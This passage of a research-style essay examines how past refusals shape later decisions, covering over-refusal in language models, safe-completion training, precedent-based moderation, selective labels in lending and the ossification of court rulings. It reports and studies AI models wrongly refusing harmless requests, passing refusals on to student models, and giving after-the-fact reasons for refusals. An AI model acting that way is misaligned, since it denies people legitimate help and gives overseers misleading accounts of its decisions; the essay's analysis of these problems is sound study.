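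In another test, the researchers added the stock statement only to the 51 or so responses whose prompts contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72 per cent of harmless "shoot" prompts, down from 88 per cent, while prompts with "drug", "kill" or "steal" were unaffected. The results for "money" are less convincing, because the share of harmless "money" prompts answered fell from 60 to 36 per cent when the statement accompanied that word, but also fell to 42 per cent when the statement accompanied any of the other words. Each figure comes from only 50 prompts, so the fall for "kill", from 82 to 76 per cent, amounts to three prompts.

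One-sentence rationales about as long as a stock statement kept most of the advantage of rationales, so length doesn't explain it. The ranking was also the same for models with about 70 billion parameters and for training data with up to 2,048 refusals.

### Written rules and past examples

Developers can also give a model rules or earlier decisions when it decides a case, without retraining it. Majumdar and colleagues compare the choice between rules and decisions to that between civil law, which emphasises written codes, and common law, which draws on earlier rulings. In their Bluesky study, they tested models with parts of the written policy and, separately, with ten moderated posts per label plus ten safe posts.

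In this study, the detailed rules and exceptions were the most useful part of the written policy. Adding them to short definitions of the labels roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and improved every model's F1 score. The general principles behind the policy also helped, but adding them to the detailed rules slightly increased flagging.

The best F1 score mentioned earlier, 0.60, came from Google's Gemini 3.5 with the full written policy. It scored 0.59 with the best set of examples, but the difference means little because only 27 of the 1,000 randomly chosen posts were unsafe. Gemma 4, an open model, caught 92 per cent of the unsafe posts with examples and 67 per cent with rules, but more of its flags were false alarms when it used examples. Using examples also cost 2.7 times as much for Gemini 3.5 and 32 times as much for GPT-5.6, because the model had to process them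 all again for each new post.

The best examples were the most typical posts for each label. Using the posts most similar to the one under review made models flag too much, often for rudeness. One likely cause is that Bluesky had moderated all of those similar posts, while the ten safe examples came from the accounts of verified organisations. The models were therefore given no similar posts that Bluesky had left alone.

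### Adding precedents to rules

Mazzoni and Failla did supply similar cases of both kinds. They tested Jev and Laya, two models that read ordinary text but return a choice and a probability instead of a written response. For each comment, they retrieved the five most similar earlier comments and the decisions on them. The model then had to choose which rule the new comment broke, or that it broke none. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

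| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and precedents | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7 | 65.1 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| Reddit, standard test set | 48.4 | 53.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 |
| Facebook's hate-speech policies | 29.4 | 51.6 | 6.2 | 15.5 |

Precedents improved Jev's accuracy by 12.35, 5.20 and 22.20 percentage points. Laya improved much less, and its accuracy fell slightly in the six large communities. Jev scored 53.6 per cent on the Reddit comments, which is only slightly better than the 50 per cent a model would score by never finding a violation, since half of the comments broke no rule.

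Adding written rules to precedents had almost no effect on Jev. When it could choose only from the rules broken in the five retrieved cases, or none, it scored 50.9 per cent on the Facebook policies with precedents alone and 50.8 per cent with the written rules added. The researchers also replaced the policy names with arbitrary codes, and Jev scored 52.5 per cent. It could apparently match a new post to a group of similar ones without being told what they had in common. A recorded reason can therefore help by sorting past cases, even if the model can't read it as an explanation.

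Precedents can be useful even without reasons. When Jev received five similar posts marked only "safe" or "unsafe", its AUC on Majumdar and colleagues' Bluesky posts rose from 0.893 to 0.936. The labels came from the researchers' careful review rather than Bluesky's moderation service, and the similar posts included safe ones. Both differences from the earlier test may help explain why similar cases helped here but did harm there.

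A platform can change a written rule by editing a sentence, but it has to find and update every precedent decided under the old rule. Mazzoni and Failla also warn that precedents may repeat past inconsistency or bias.

### Safe-completion training

OpenAI has moved away from training models on a simple choice between answering and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains the change with two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model answered the prompt that read like an engineering problem and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason about a written policy before responding, but access to the policy's reasoning did not stop it from reacting to the wording.

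In the first stage of the new method, a model receives the relevant policy with each prompt and writes out its reasoning and a response. In the second, OpenAI trains the model to produce the same reasoning and response without seeing the policy. The response can be a full answer, a safe completion that gives only general guidance, or a refusal with a short reason and some alternatives.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, with the reward

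r = h × s

where h is the response's helpfulness and s its safety, each scored from 0 to 1. A response can count as helpful because it does what the user asked, or because it offers safe alternatives and a well-reasoned refusal. With invented scores, the fireworks question might work out as follows.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
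| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with a reason and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

The last two responses would have scored the same under a reward based only on whether the model had refused. OpenAI also changed the policy that determines s. The old policy was based on whether a prompt sought advice for wrongdoing, and the new one is based on whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. The model should still refuse someone who states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information is harmless.

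Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The model with the new training was safer on prompts that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on the rest. Its safe responses were also more helpful than the other model's. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but not for the effect of giving reasons, because the new training also rewarded partial answers. The researchers also scored helpfulness only on safe responses, so the scores cover a different set of responses for each model.

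*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that aims to make a model's refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests it refuses.

### The 2026 Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values, including minimising harm and faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI is exploring training methods meant to teach models why its principles matter. It acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

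A model that knows the purpose of a rule can apply it to cases nobody foresaw, but it can also stretch the rule too far. According to a passage from OpenAI's Model Spec quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that follows instructions only literally fails in unanticipated cases, while one that privately decides what people really want substitutes its judgment for theirs. The Spec directs the model to raise such considerations with the user and leave the decision to them.

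Mowshowitz criticises many of the Spec's new examples because their answers are overdetermined, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The hunting-knife post has the same weakness. If a platform banned both weapons and private sales, either rule would justify removing the post, and a model couldn't learn from it how to treat a post selling a bicycle.

The experiments give OpenAI's plan only indirect support. Kim and Kim found that specific explanations of individual refusals worked better than generic ones, and Majumdar and colleagues found that general principles helped less than detailed rules. Neither study tested whether training on broad values improves a model's decisions in unfamiliar situations.

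### Incomplete reasons and reasons written afterwards

People sometimes decide first and find a reason later. A moderator who closes a heated thread might record "incivility" as the reason for every comment in it, including the polite ones. A loan officer who dislikes an applicant's accent might write "income too low". A model trained on such records could learn that polite comments are uncivil or that an adequate income is too low. The written reason would also make the mistake look justified.

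Language models' explanations are open to the same doubt. Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to justify their decisions with excerpts from Bluesky's policy. When the models chose the same label, they cited similar rules, with a rank correlation of 0.82. When they chose different labels, the correlation fell to 0.58, as each tended to cite rules that supported its own label. This could happen if the rules had led to the decisions, but also if each model had chosen a label first and then a rule to fit it. Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision and cited the better supporting rules when the models disagreed, but the two researchers agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance.

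Safe-completion training doesn't ensure that a model gives its real reason for refusing. The models that score helpfulness and safety receive only the prompt and the final response, so a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the refusal could score as high as the true one.

How serious the objection is depends on how the reasons will be used. An editing model partly wrote the rationales in Kim and Kim's experiment, and they still helped. A reason written afterwards can help teach a model which requests to refuse if it identifies what makes a request harmful. It is much weaker evidence of why somebody refused a past case, which an investigator looking for bias would want to know.

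An investigator can sometimes catch a false or incomplete reason by checking whether it also fits accepted cases. Suppose the loan officer wrote "income too low" on 100 refusals but approved 150 people with the same incomes and otherwise similar files. Income can't be the whole explanation, although the comparison doesn't show what else mattered. An investigator can't do this check with an objection log, because it has no entries for the people the officer approved.

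## Ossification: how past refusals come to fix later ones

Past refusals ossify when they persist after the evidence or policy behind them has changed or proved wrong. For example, a loan officer who refuses a good application with the note "income too low" has made one mistake, but it does more damage if that refusal then shapes later decisions.

For example, a platform might remove posts that recommend an unlicensed medicine, then drop its rule against them once regulators license the medicine. If a classifier trained on the old removals keeps removing such posts, those refusals have ossified.

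Consistency means treating similar cases alike. A platform that removed every such post while the medicine was unlicensed was consistent, and its users knew what to expect. Ossification also differs from ordinary bias. The original removals were correct under the rules of the time, so they became wrong without anyone being biased. A lender can be biased without its refusals ossifying, if it unfairly refuses one group of applicants but notices this in new data and changes course.

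### Four premises

The argument that refusals tend to ossify rests on four premises:

- Refused cases yield no outcomes, so evidence that a refusal was wrong never appears.
- The next model learns only from cases that the last one accepted.
- A refusal deters people from bringing similar cases.
- Later decisions follow earlier ones.

Refusals can ossify even if some of these conditions don't hold. When outcomes are missing and each model learns only from accepted cases, a wrong refusal can last because nothing contradicts it. When decision makers copy earlier decisions, the refusal can last despite contrary evidence. Deterrence makes both problems worse because it leaves fewer cases in which anyone could notice the mistake.

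| Field | No outcomes for refused cases | Learning only from accepted cases | Deterrence | Following earlier decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Mostly true | Often true | Plausible | Not required |
| Courts | Partly true | False | Likely | Required in common law |
| Content moderation | Partly true | False | Plausible | True if old removals serve as labels |
| Language models | Partly true | Usually false | Probably weak | True if developers reuse old refusals |

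A lender that retrains its model on data from its own borrowers satisfies both premises about missing evidence, although other lenders' records can supply some outcomes. A judge who dismisses a claim can't see what would have followed from upholding it, but she still learns from the arguments and evidence she heard. A platform can reread a deleted post, and its classifier learns from both removed and kept posts. Developers of language models choose their training prompts and can rewrite the answers. The main danger in moderation and language models is therefore reusing old decisions without checking them.

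Deterrence is harder to assess. An applicant may stop applying after two refusals, and a user may avoid a word that got an earlier post removed. Chatbots probably deter people least, because someone else will usually ask the same question.

### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain observed that a cat that jumps on a hot stove will never jump on a stove again, even a cold one (recounted in Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*). Denrell and March's *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001) describes the same pattern in people and organisations. A learner that repeats whatever has gone well becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are.

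The bias arises because only some mistakes produce the evidence needed to correct them. A lender that overestimates a group of applicants sees them default and revises its opinion, but one that underestimates them stops lending to them and so doesn't find out whether they would have repaid.

The bias remains even if the lender makes fewer loans instead of stopping, as Denrell (2024) shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. To adapt his numerical example to lending, suppose that many lenders each try a new type of applicant whose true average profit per loan is zero. Profits on single loans are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each lender makes two loans, then ten more if the first two were profitable on average, or one more if they weren't.

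A lender whose first two loans average +1 makes ten more, which have an expected average of zero, so its expected overall average is 2/12, or 0.17. A lender whose first two loans average −1 makes only one more, so its expected overall average is −2/3, or −0.67. Later loans therefore dilute early good luck much more than early bad luck.

The average error across all the lenders is

−σ√k × (h − l) / (√(2π) × (k + l) × (k + h))

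where σ is the standard deviation, k is the number of first loans, and h and l are the numbers of further loans after a good and a bad start. In the example this comes to −0.14, and 59 per cent of the lenders end up with an average below zero. If lenders made no further loans at all after a bad start, the error would grow to −0.24. If they made the same number whatever happened, it would disappear.

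These lenders give every loan equal weight. A Bayesian lender starts with a reasonable expectation and changes it less when it has little data. Denrell proves that Bayesian lenders have no bias on average, but that with normal distributions most of them still end up with an estimate below their initial expectation. A minority with high estimates offsets them.

The error of the simple averages shrinks towards zero as a lender makes more loans, so the lender will eventually correct itself unless it stops lending completely. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) models a more severe case, in which each acceptance adds to what a decision maker knows and each rejection resets that knowledge to a basic level. A bank might resemble this if it stopped lending to farms and lost the staff who understood farming.

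*Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this research, describes a 2016 study of company executives by Dittmar and Duchin. Executives who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later took on less debt and invested less than others. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that their caution was mistaken.

Denrell and March find that learners who adapt more slowly or less precisely are less biased against risky and new options, but also stay longer with options that really are bad. A lender that gives every new group a long trial will wrongly refuse fewer good groups but lose more money on bad ones.

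### Retraining on accepted applicants

A model that retrains on its own decisions can get stuck in the same way. In the extreme example described earlier from Valdrighi and colleagues, every applicant would repay, but the lender accepts only the tenth of them with the value +1 on the recorded feature, x, and refuses the rest, who have −1. If θ is the weight the model gives this feature, its estimate is

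P(repay | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θx))

The lender accepts anyone with an estimated chance of at least 50 per cent. Suppose the weight starts at 0.1 and can be anything from 0 to 5. The table shows what happens when the lender retrains on its loans to the +1 group. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome, so lower is better.

| | Before retraining (θ = 0.1) | After retraining (θ = 5) |
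|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that the +1 group repays | 52.5% | 99.3% |
| Estimated chance that the −1 group repays | 47.5% | 0.7% |
| Log loss on borrowers | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Log loss on all applicants | 0.73 | 4.51 |

The lender can measure the model's loss only on its borrowers, and that loss falls almost to zero. The model now gives 90 per cent of applicants less than a 1 per cent chance of repaying, although its training data includes no loans to any of them. Retraining again changes nothing, because the lender accepts the same people and they all repay.

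The example depends on a rigid model. If the model also had a baseline score for all applicants, retraining on the good results could raise that baseline, and the lender might begin to accept the −1 group.

The researchers' remedy keeps refused applicants in the training data. The lender doesn't know whether they would repay, but it may be able to set a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the chance. At worst, these limits are 0 and 1. For each refused applicant, training then uses the loss

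loss if default + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ))

where Δ is the loss if the applicant would repay minus the loss if she would default. This is always slightly higher than the worst expected loss the limits allow. It therefore penalises a model for being confident about people whose outcomes nobody knows.

In the example, if the lender knows nothing about the refused group, this formula gives a weight of about 0.105 instead of 5. The model then gives the −1 group a 47 per cent chance of repaying. That is much less wrong than 0.7 per cent but still under 50, so the lender still refuses all of them. If the lender could establish that at least one in nine of them would repay, the weight would fall to zero and the lender would accept everyone. In this case, the remedy prevents false certainty but needs some outside knowledge to reverse the refusals.

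Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds of retraining, the model's weights will stay within a distance of

κ / (1 − η)

from the weights the lender would reach if it knew everyone's outcomes. Here κ is the largest gap that one round of the worst-case method can open up compared with full knowledge. The other quantity, η, is the largest fraction of a difference between two models that can survive a round of retraining with full knowledge. It depends on how strongly people respond to the model, and the proof requires it to be below 1.

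The proof doesn't show that the model ever converges, and it limits errors in the weights rather than in decisions. In the example, nobody responds to the model, so η is zero and the maximum distance from the ideal weight is 0.105. A model that close to the ideal still refuses 90 per cent of applicants.

A lender can narrow its limits on refused applicants' chances of repaying by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances. Suppose the chance can change by no more than 15 percentage points for each unit of difference between applicants. If borrowers of one type repay 60 per cent of the time, refused applicants one unit away must have between a 45 and 75 per cent chance of repaying.

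The researchers tested this in a simulation based on American credit scores, in which each model's decisions also changed people's scores. Over 400 rounds of retraining, the average gap between the limits for refused applicants narrowed to about 8 percentage points. The model performed almost as well as one that had everyone's outcomes. Another method, which reused data from earlier models without such limits, did about as badly as training on accepted applicants alone.

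In the main test, the researchers gave the method the correct figure for how fast the chance of repayment can change. A lender with a fixed threshold can't learn this figure from its borrowers. When the researchers used a figure 50 per cent too high, the final distance from the ideal weights rose from 0.212 to 0.282. A figure 50 per cent too low reduced the distance to 0.159, but the resulting limits may be too narrow to include the true value for some applicants. In another experiment, the researchers estimated the figure from a small group of applicants accepted at random, which is a form of exploration.

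### Disputes that never reach court

Courts depend on other people to bring them cases, so legal scholars have thought hard about which cases arrive. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the disputes that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes. Their model, as Klerman and Lee explain in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, has the two sides go to trial only if

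P(plaintiff's estimate) − P(defendant's estimate) > (C − S) / J

Both estimates are of the plaintiff's chance of winning. C is the combined cost of a trial, S the combined cost of settling and J the damages at stake. If the plaintiff isn't much more optimistic than the defendant, both can save money by settling.

Each side judges the facts with some error. In a close case, the plaintiff might estimate a 50 per cent chance of winning and the defendant 16 per cent, a gap of 34 points. In a weak case, a disagreement of the same size about the facts might produce estimates of 2.2 and 0.1 per cent, a gap of about 2 points. If a trial would cost an extra 20 per cent of the damages, only the close case goes to trial.

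This suggests how a refusal could deter the cases that would test it. Once a court has clearly rejected a type of claim, both sides expect similar claims to fail. They have little to disagree about, so the court rarely hears such a claim again. But the model treats the legal standard as fixed, which leaves out people who sue to change it.

Priest and Klein are best known for predicting that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs will win about half of all trials. Klerman and Lee find only modest support for this but strong evidence that trials are unrepresentative of disputes as a whole. In one study of medical malpractice, experts reviewed the files of settled and tried claims. Of the claims in which a doctor had made an error, 10 per cent went to trial, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Another study examined thirteenth-century prosecutions from a period when judges took jury verdicts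 even in cases the parties had settled. Juries found 82 per cent of defendants guilty in the unsettled cases and 37 per cent in the settled ones.

So strong cases were less likely to reach trial in one setting and more likely in the other. A third study, of New York City cases, found little or no difference between the value of settlements and the expected value of trials. A court therefore can't assume that the cases it hears are stronger or weaker than those that settle. These comparisons also don't measure whether one ruling deters later claims.

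*Endogenous cases and the evolution of the common law* (Parameswaran, 2018) models that deterrence directly. A court regulates a series of firms whose production disturbs their neighbours. It doesn't know how much harm the disturbance does, but it learns more from each case. Its rulings divide production levels into those that are clearly lawful, clearly unlawful and not yet settled.

For example, suppose the court has allowed production up to 40 units and ruled that anything above 60 is unlawful. The ideal limit is 55, but the court doesn't know that. A firm that produced 50 units would earn a little more but might have to pay damages. If the risk outweighs the extra profit, the firm stays at 40. Every later firm faces the same choice, so no case between 40 and 60 ever arises and the court learns nothing more. This is why the law settles in Parameswaran's model, with some uncertainty remaining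 and possibly an inefficient rule.

A broad ruling can turn a guess into law because it covers cases the court is still unsure about. A narrow ruling covers only cases whose right answer the court has learned, but it leaves more of the law unsettled, which may deter firms from useful activity.

Cameron and Kornhauser (2023), in *Learning the Law Together*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, judges also learn case by case, and the order of cases affects how the law develops, but the law eventually converges on the best rule. It converges faster when people change their behaviour in response to rulings, because more of the later cases then contain new information. Which result holds depends on whether people move towards the unsettled area or stay away from it.

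Other economists have argued that bad rules get corrected because they cause larger losses, which give people more reason to fight them in court. Actual law doesn't clearly follow any of these theories. In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer traced the economic loss rule, which restricts lawsuits over purely financial harm, through 465 American appeal decisions in construction disputes from 1970 to 2005. The law did not settle on a stable rule, and it developed differently in different states. In this area, at least, early rulings did not fix later ones, and the courts did not converge on a best rule.

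Someone who expects to face the same question many times may also go to some trouble to have it answered. Parameswaran and Samuel (2025) predict in *The Evolution of the Common Law with Strategic Litigants* that defendants with long-term interests will sometimes create test cases to force a court to clarify the law. A refused loan applicant has no comparable option, since she can't make the lender grant a loan to see what happens.

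### Why decision makers follow precedent

Hathaway argues in *Path Dependence in the Law* that *stare decisis*, the common-law practice of following precedent, makes the law path-dependent, meaning that its present state depends on how it got there. She describes this dependence in three ways. Each decision makes a similar one more likely next time. When the law changes, the new rule develops from the existing one. And the order in which questions arise can affect the answers.

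If a platform had no rule on private sales, the order in which it reviewed cases could affect the rule it adopted. It might ban all private sales if the first listing it reviewed offered a hunting knife. If that listing offered a bicycle instead, the platform might allow private sales and later ban only weapons. The legal scholar Schauer argues that a judge who focuses on the case before her can write a worse rule when that case is unlike most of the cases the rule will govern.

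The main defence of precedent is that it makes decisions predictable. A seller who can look up how the platform treated earlier listings knows what she may post. Precedent also supports equal treatment, because two people who post the same listing a month apart get the same answer, even from different moderators. *The Path Dependence of the Law* adds that precedent restrains decision makers with unusual personal views.

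Following precedent can benefit even judges who disagree with it. Cameron, Kornhauser and Parameswaran (2019), in *Stare decisis and judicial log-rolls*, describe this as a bargain. Suppose one judge thinks drivers are careless above 60 miles an hour, another thinks they are careless only above 80, and each cares more about cases further from her own limit. They could agree on 70. The lenient judge must then rule against a driver at 75, which she minds only slightly. In return, the strict judge stops ruling against drivers at 65, which the lenient judge minded much more. The strict judge gains in the same way from cases between 70 and 80.

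These are good reasons to repeat a decision one would not have made, and so to accept some wrong refusals. But the same habits can hide changes in conditions. According to *The Path Dependence of the Law*, judges have less need to justify a decision if they see nothing new in the case, so they may fail to notice what has changed. Hathaway concludes that courts should consider following precedent less strictly where path dependence is especially harmful.

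The case for following precedent is weaker when a classifier has learned from old removals. Courts publish their reasons, and a higher court can openly overrule an earlier decision. A user usually can't look up which old removals influenced a classifier, so they do little to help her predict what it will remove. Engineers also can't undo one removal's influence on a trained model as easily as they can correct a database entry.

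### Relabelled precedents after a policy change

*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a moderation system that keeps its precedents outside the model. Researchers at Xiaohongshu, the company behind the Chinese social network RedNote, tested it in November 2026. One model turns each post's text, images and video into a short structured description that includes quotations from the post. The system then finds the 16 most similar precedents in a library of 40,000. Each one that is similar enough counts as one vote for its label, and the post gets the label with the most votes. If none is similar enough, a person decides.

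Suppose a system labels a post by majority vote among nine precedents, five labeled "high risk" and four "safe". It labels the post high risk. If a new policy makes two of the five safe, moderators can relabel those two without retraining a model, and the system will label the next similar post safe by six votes to three.

The researchers used 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, which expert moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They then introduced four exemptions that could lower a post's risk level, for example if it was about missing a former partner or only gave legal advice. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts without changing their content, so a system that kept following the old policy would be too strict.

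The table gives each method's precision, averaged over the four levels. Precision is the share of posts assigned to a level that belong there.

| Method | What it had after the change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | Precedents with new labels | 84.6% | 82.9% |
| Class-RAG | Policy text and an editable library, with no mention of an update | 79.5% | 66.0% |
| Fine-tuned model | Policy text from training, with no mention of retraining | 77.2% | 65.1% |
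| Fixed examples | Precedents with old labels | 64.9% | 54.1% |
| Llama Guard | General safety categories | 58.8% | 50.3% |
| Prompt only | Policy text in the prompt | 49.8% | 45.9% |

The effect was even clearer on safe posts. The fine-tuned model recognised 85.0 per cent of them under the old policy and 67.5 per cent under the new one. CaseLaw recognised 88.3 per cent under the old policy and 88.0 per cent under the new one.

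But the comparison is fair only if the researchers updated every method for the change. CaseLaw received the new labels, while the method with fixed examples kept the old ones by design. The paper doesn't report that the researchers retrained the fine-tuned model or showed it the new policy. Class-RAG, an earlier system that gives a fine-tuned model similar examples, also has a library that moderators can edit, but the paper doesn't state whether anyone edited it for this test.

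Class-RAG, the fine-tuned model, the fixed examples and Llama Guard all lost between 14 and 17 per cent of their earlier precision. The size of these falls suggests that they kept applying the old policy. If a model was right 77 per cent of the time and a fifth of the correct answers then changed, its old answers would still be right in about 62 per cent of cases. A few of its old mistakes would also become correct, bringing the total close to the 65 per cent observed.

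The test is therefore good evidence that old labels produce outdated refusals and that relabelling precedents can prevent them. It doesn't show that a fine-tuned model retrained on the same new labels would do worse than CaseLaw. CaseLaw's practical advantage is that moderators can update it without retraining anything.

When a policy changes, moderators still have to find the precedents it affects. Lu, Li and colleagues describe how moderators search by keyword and by similarity to sample posts, then check the results by hand. Any precedent they miss will keep influencing decisions according to the old policy.

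The library can itself become biased. When the researchers made the most common label eight times as frequent as the rarest, in a library of the same size, the average F1 score fell from 83.8 to 69.3 per cent, and the share of posts the system recognised at its worst level fell from 76.6 to 51.4 per cent. If a library collected mostly removals, they could outweigh the few precedents for keeping a post.

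That could happen gradually, because CaseLaw adds cases from its own moderation log. Moderators check a sample from each batch and admit the batch if they agree with at least 95 per cent of the labels. This keeps most errors out, but up to one label in twenty in the sample can be wrong, and every admitted error then counts as a precedent in the vote on later posts.

### Refusals passed between language models

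Developers often train a newer language model, the student, on responses written by an older one, the teacher. If the teacher wrongly refuses some harmless requests, its mistakes could reach the student in two ways.

Suppose a developer asks a teacher model 1,000 harmless chemistry questions and it refuses 50. If the developer keeps all the responses, the student model trains on 50 wrongful refusals as if they were correct. The student might reproduce fewer than 50, because the 950 answers teach it to help with similar questions. It might also refuse more, because training a model to refuse one prompt can make it refuse similar ones, as the experiments on over-refusal found.

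If the developer instead deletes the 50 refusals, the student gets no examples of those questions and has to rely on similar questions and on whatever it learned earlier. This is closer to the lender that trains only on its own borrowers. Xue and colleagues used this kind of filter when they kept only the rewritten prompts that GPT-4o answered. Any harmless prompt that GPT-4o wrongly refused would have dropped out, even though it might have been a useful example of what not to refuse.

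None of the refusal-training experiments described earlier measured how many of a teacher's wrongful refusals its student repeats. A researcher could measure this by training two copies of the same model on the same prompts, one with the teacher's wrongful refusals and one with correct answers in their place. The difference in over-refusal between the copies would be the effect of the teacher's mistakes. Repeating the process with each student as the next teacher would show whether the mistakes grow or fade.

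Commercial models give only indirect evidence. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 refused slightly more harmless prompts than Sonnet 4.6, but Claude Fable 5.1 refused fewer than Fable 5, so wrongful refusals evidently don't have to increase with each new model. The published rates don't distinguish between refusals a model picked up from an earlier model and those its developers taught it directly, and developers may have found and corrected some of the inherited ones.

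## Testing refused cases: how a wrong refusal can be found

A lender that suspects it has been wrong to refuse a group of applicants can lend to a few of them and see who repays. Deliberately accepting some cases that would otherwise be refused, to learn their outcomes, is called exploration. The lender learns how often refused cases would have turned out badly, which an outcome record doesn't show, but loses money on any loans that aren't repaid.

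### The cost of a test

Suppose a repaid loan earns $100 and a default loses $300. If a share r of a group would repay, the average profit per loan is

100 × r − 300 × (1 − r)

which is zero when r is 75 per cent. The lender believes that a certain group repays 70 per cent of the time. It would expect to lose $20 on each loan, so it refuses them all. Testing 40 of these applicants would cost $800 in expectation.

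But if 85 per cent of the group would repay, each loan would earn $40 on average, and lending to 1,000 later applicants would earn $40,000. If the lender saw even a 2 per cent chance that the true rate was 85 per cent, the expected gain would be $800, and a test that settled the question would pay for itself.

Forty loans are too few to settle whether lending to the group is profitable. If the true repayment rate is 70 per cent, there is about a one in five chance that more than 30 of the 40 borrowers repay and the group looks profitable. Lending to the next 1,000 applicants would then lose $20,000. If the true rate is 85 per cent, there is a 7 per cent chance that 30 or fewer repay and a good group looks bad. If the lender knows that the rate is one of these two and chooses the best cut-off, the chance of the higher rate has to be nearly 5 per cent, instead of 2, to justify the cost of the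 test.

The example also leaves out the months or years before a loan's outcome is known, and any change in the economy during that time. It leaves out the harm to borrowers who default and the benefit to good applicants who get a loan. It also assumes the lender picks the 40 at random. If loan officers chose the most promising applicants, those applicants' repayments would be a poor guide to how the rest of the group would repay.

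A test may also confirm that the refusals were right. When the online lender Monedo made loans at random, two-thirds of the borrowers fell at least three months behind.

### Why a fixed threshold can fail

Most scoring systems refuse everyone below a fixed threshold, so they never run such a test. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, studied what a lender can learn under such a rule. Their lender wants the highest average value of

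d × (y − c)

where d is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal, and c is the break-even repayment rate. In their notation y is 1 if the borrower repays, the reverse of the coding used earlier. With c at 0.75, a repaid loan scores 0.25 and a default scores −0.75, the same ratio as $100 to $300.

One simulation used data on American credit scores to model a new bank. The bank breaks even at 70 per cent repayment but doesn't know how the scores relate to repayment. It begins by lending only above a cautious score, then trains a model on those borrowers and follows the model's decisions. When the bank started with a threshold of 650 or higher, the model's decisions were essentially useless, however many loans the bank had made. Some banks that started with lower thresholds came close to the best possible result.

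Retraining may not fix a lending rule that starts out too strict. Suppose a bank lends only to applicants who score above 700, when the best threshold is 650. Some learning methods change a model only when it makes mistakes on its training data. With such a method, if everyone above 700 repays as predicted, the model stays the same and the bank never lends to anyone between 650 and 700. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a bank in this position never reaches the best rule if its updates never accept a type of applicant whom the previous rule refused. If each update has a small chance of accepting such applicants, the chance that the bank has found the best rule is at most the sum of those chances.

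Much of this result comes from its premise. Real borrowers default unexpectedly, and a model may happen to extrapolate correctly below its threshold, as it did for the more lenient simulated banks. So a fixed threshold can trap a lender, but doesn't have to. Lowering the threshold lets the lender learn about the applicants who now qualify, but not about anyone still below it.

The researchers propose an "exploring" policy, which gives every type of applicant some chance of acceptance and so guarantees overlap. A bank might lend to everyone scoring above 700 and to one in 20 applicants scoring below, then count each of these lower-scoring borrowers as 20 applicants when it trains the next model. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a bank can learn the best policy from such data. The bank could choose the lower-scoring borrowers by lottery or accept every twentieth applicant. Either way, loan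 officers' unrecorded impressions don't influence who gets a test loan.

The method needs a lot of data when the chance of acceptance is small. If that chance is one in 100, a single unlucky default would count as 100 defaults. The proof also doesn't account for what the bank loses while it learns.

### Strictness as evidence accumulates

Dennis Wei of IBM Research included that loss in the calculation. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, considers a lender whose applicants all look the same. The lender has seen n outcomes, of which a share p were repayments. Its initial beliefs can count as extra outcomes. It should make the next loan if

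p − c + γ × [p × V(after a repayment) + (1 − p) × V(after a default)] > 0

Here p − c is the expected profit on the next loan, and V is the value of all decisions after the lender has seen the result. V is never below zero, because the lender can always stop lending. The factor γ, which is less than 1, makes later profits count for less. A loan with an expected loss can still be worth making, because its result can improve later decisions.

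After a repayment, the estimate rises from p to (np + 1) / (n + 1), where n is the number of outcomes the estimate is worth. Suppose two lenders both estimate a 70 per cent chance of repayment and need 75 to break even. The first lender's estimate is vague and worth only one outcome, so a single repayment would raise it to 85 per cent. The second lender has seen 100 outcomes, so a repayment would raise its estimate to only 70.3 per cent, and it would take 20 repayments in a row to reach 75. The first lender therefore has a good reason to try another loan, and the second has very little.

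Wei proves that the lowest acceptable estimate rises towards the break-even rate as n grows, so a lender should be lenient with an unfamiliar group at first and become stricter as outcomes come in. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends the rule to applicants of different types. The lender runs a separate rule for each type or, if there are too many types, replaces n with a measure of the model's confidence in its prediction. According to Wei, general-purpose exploration methods earn less because they aren't designed for decisions in which refusal produces no outcome.

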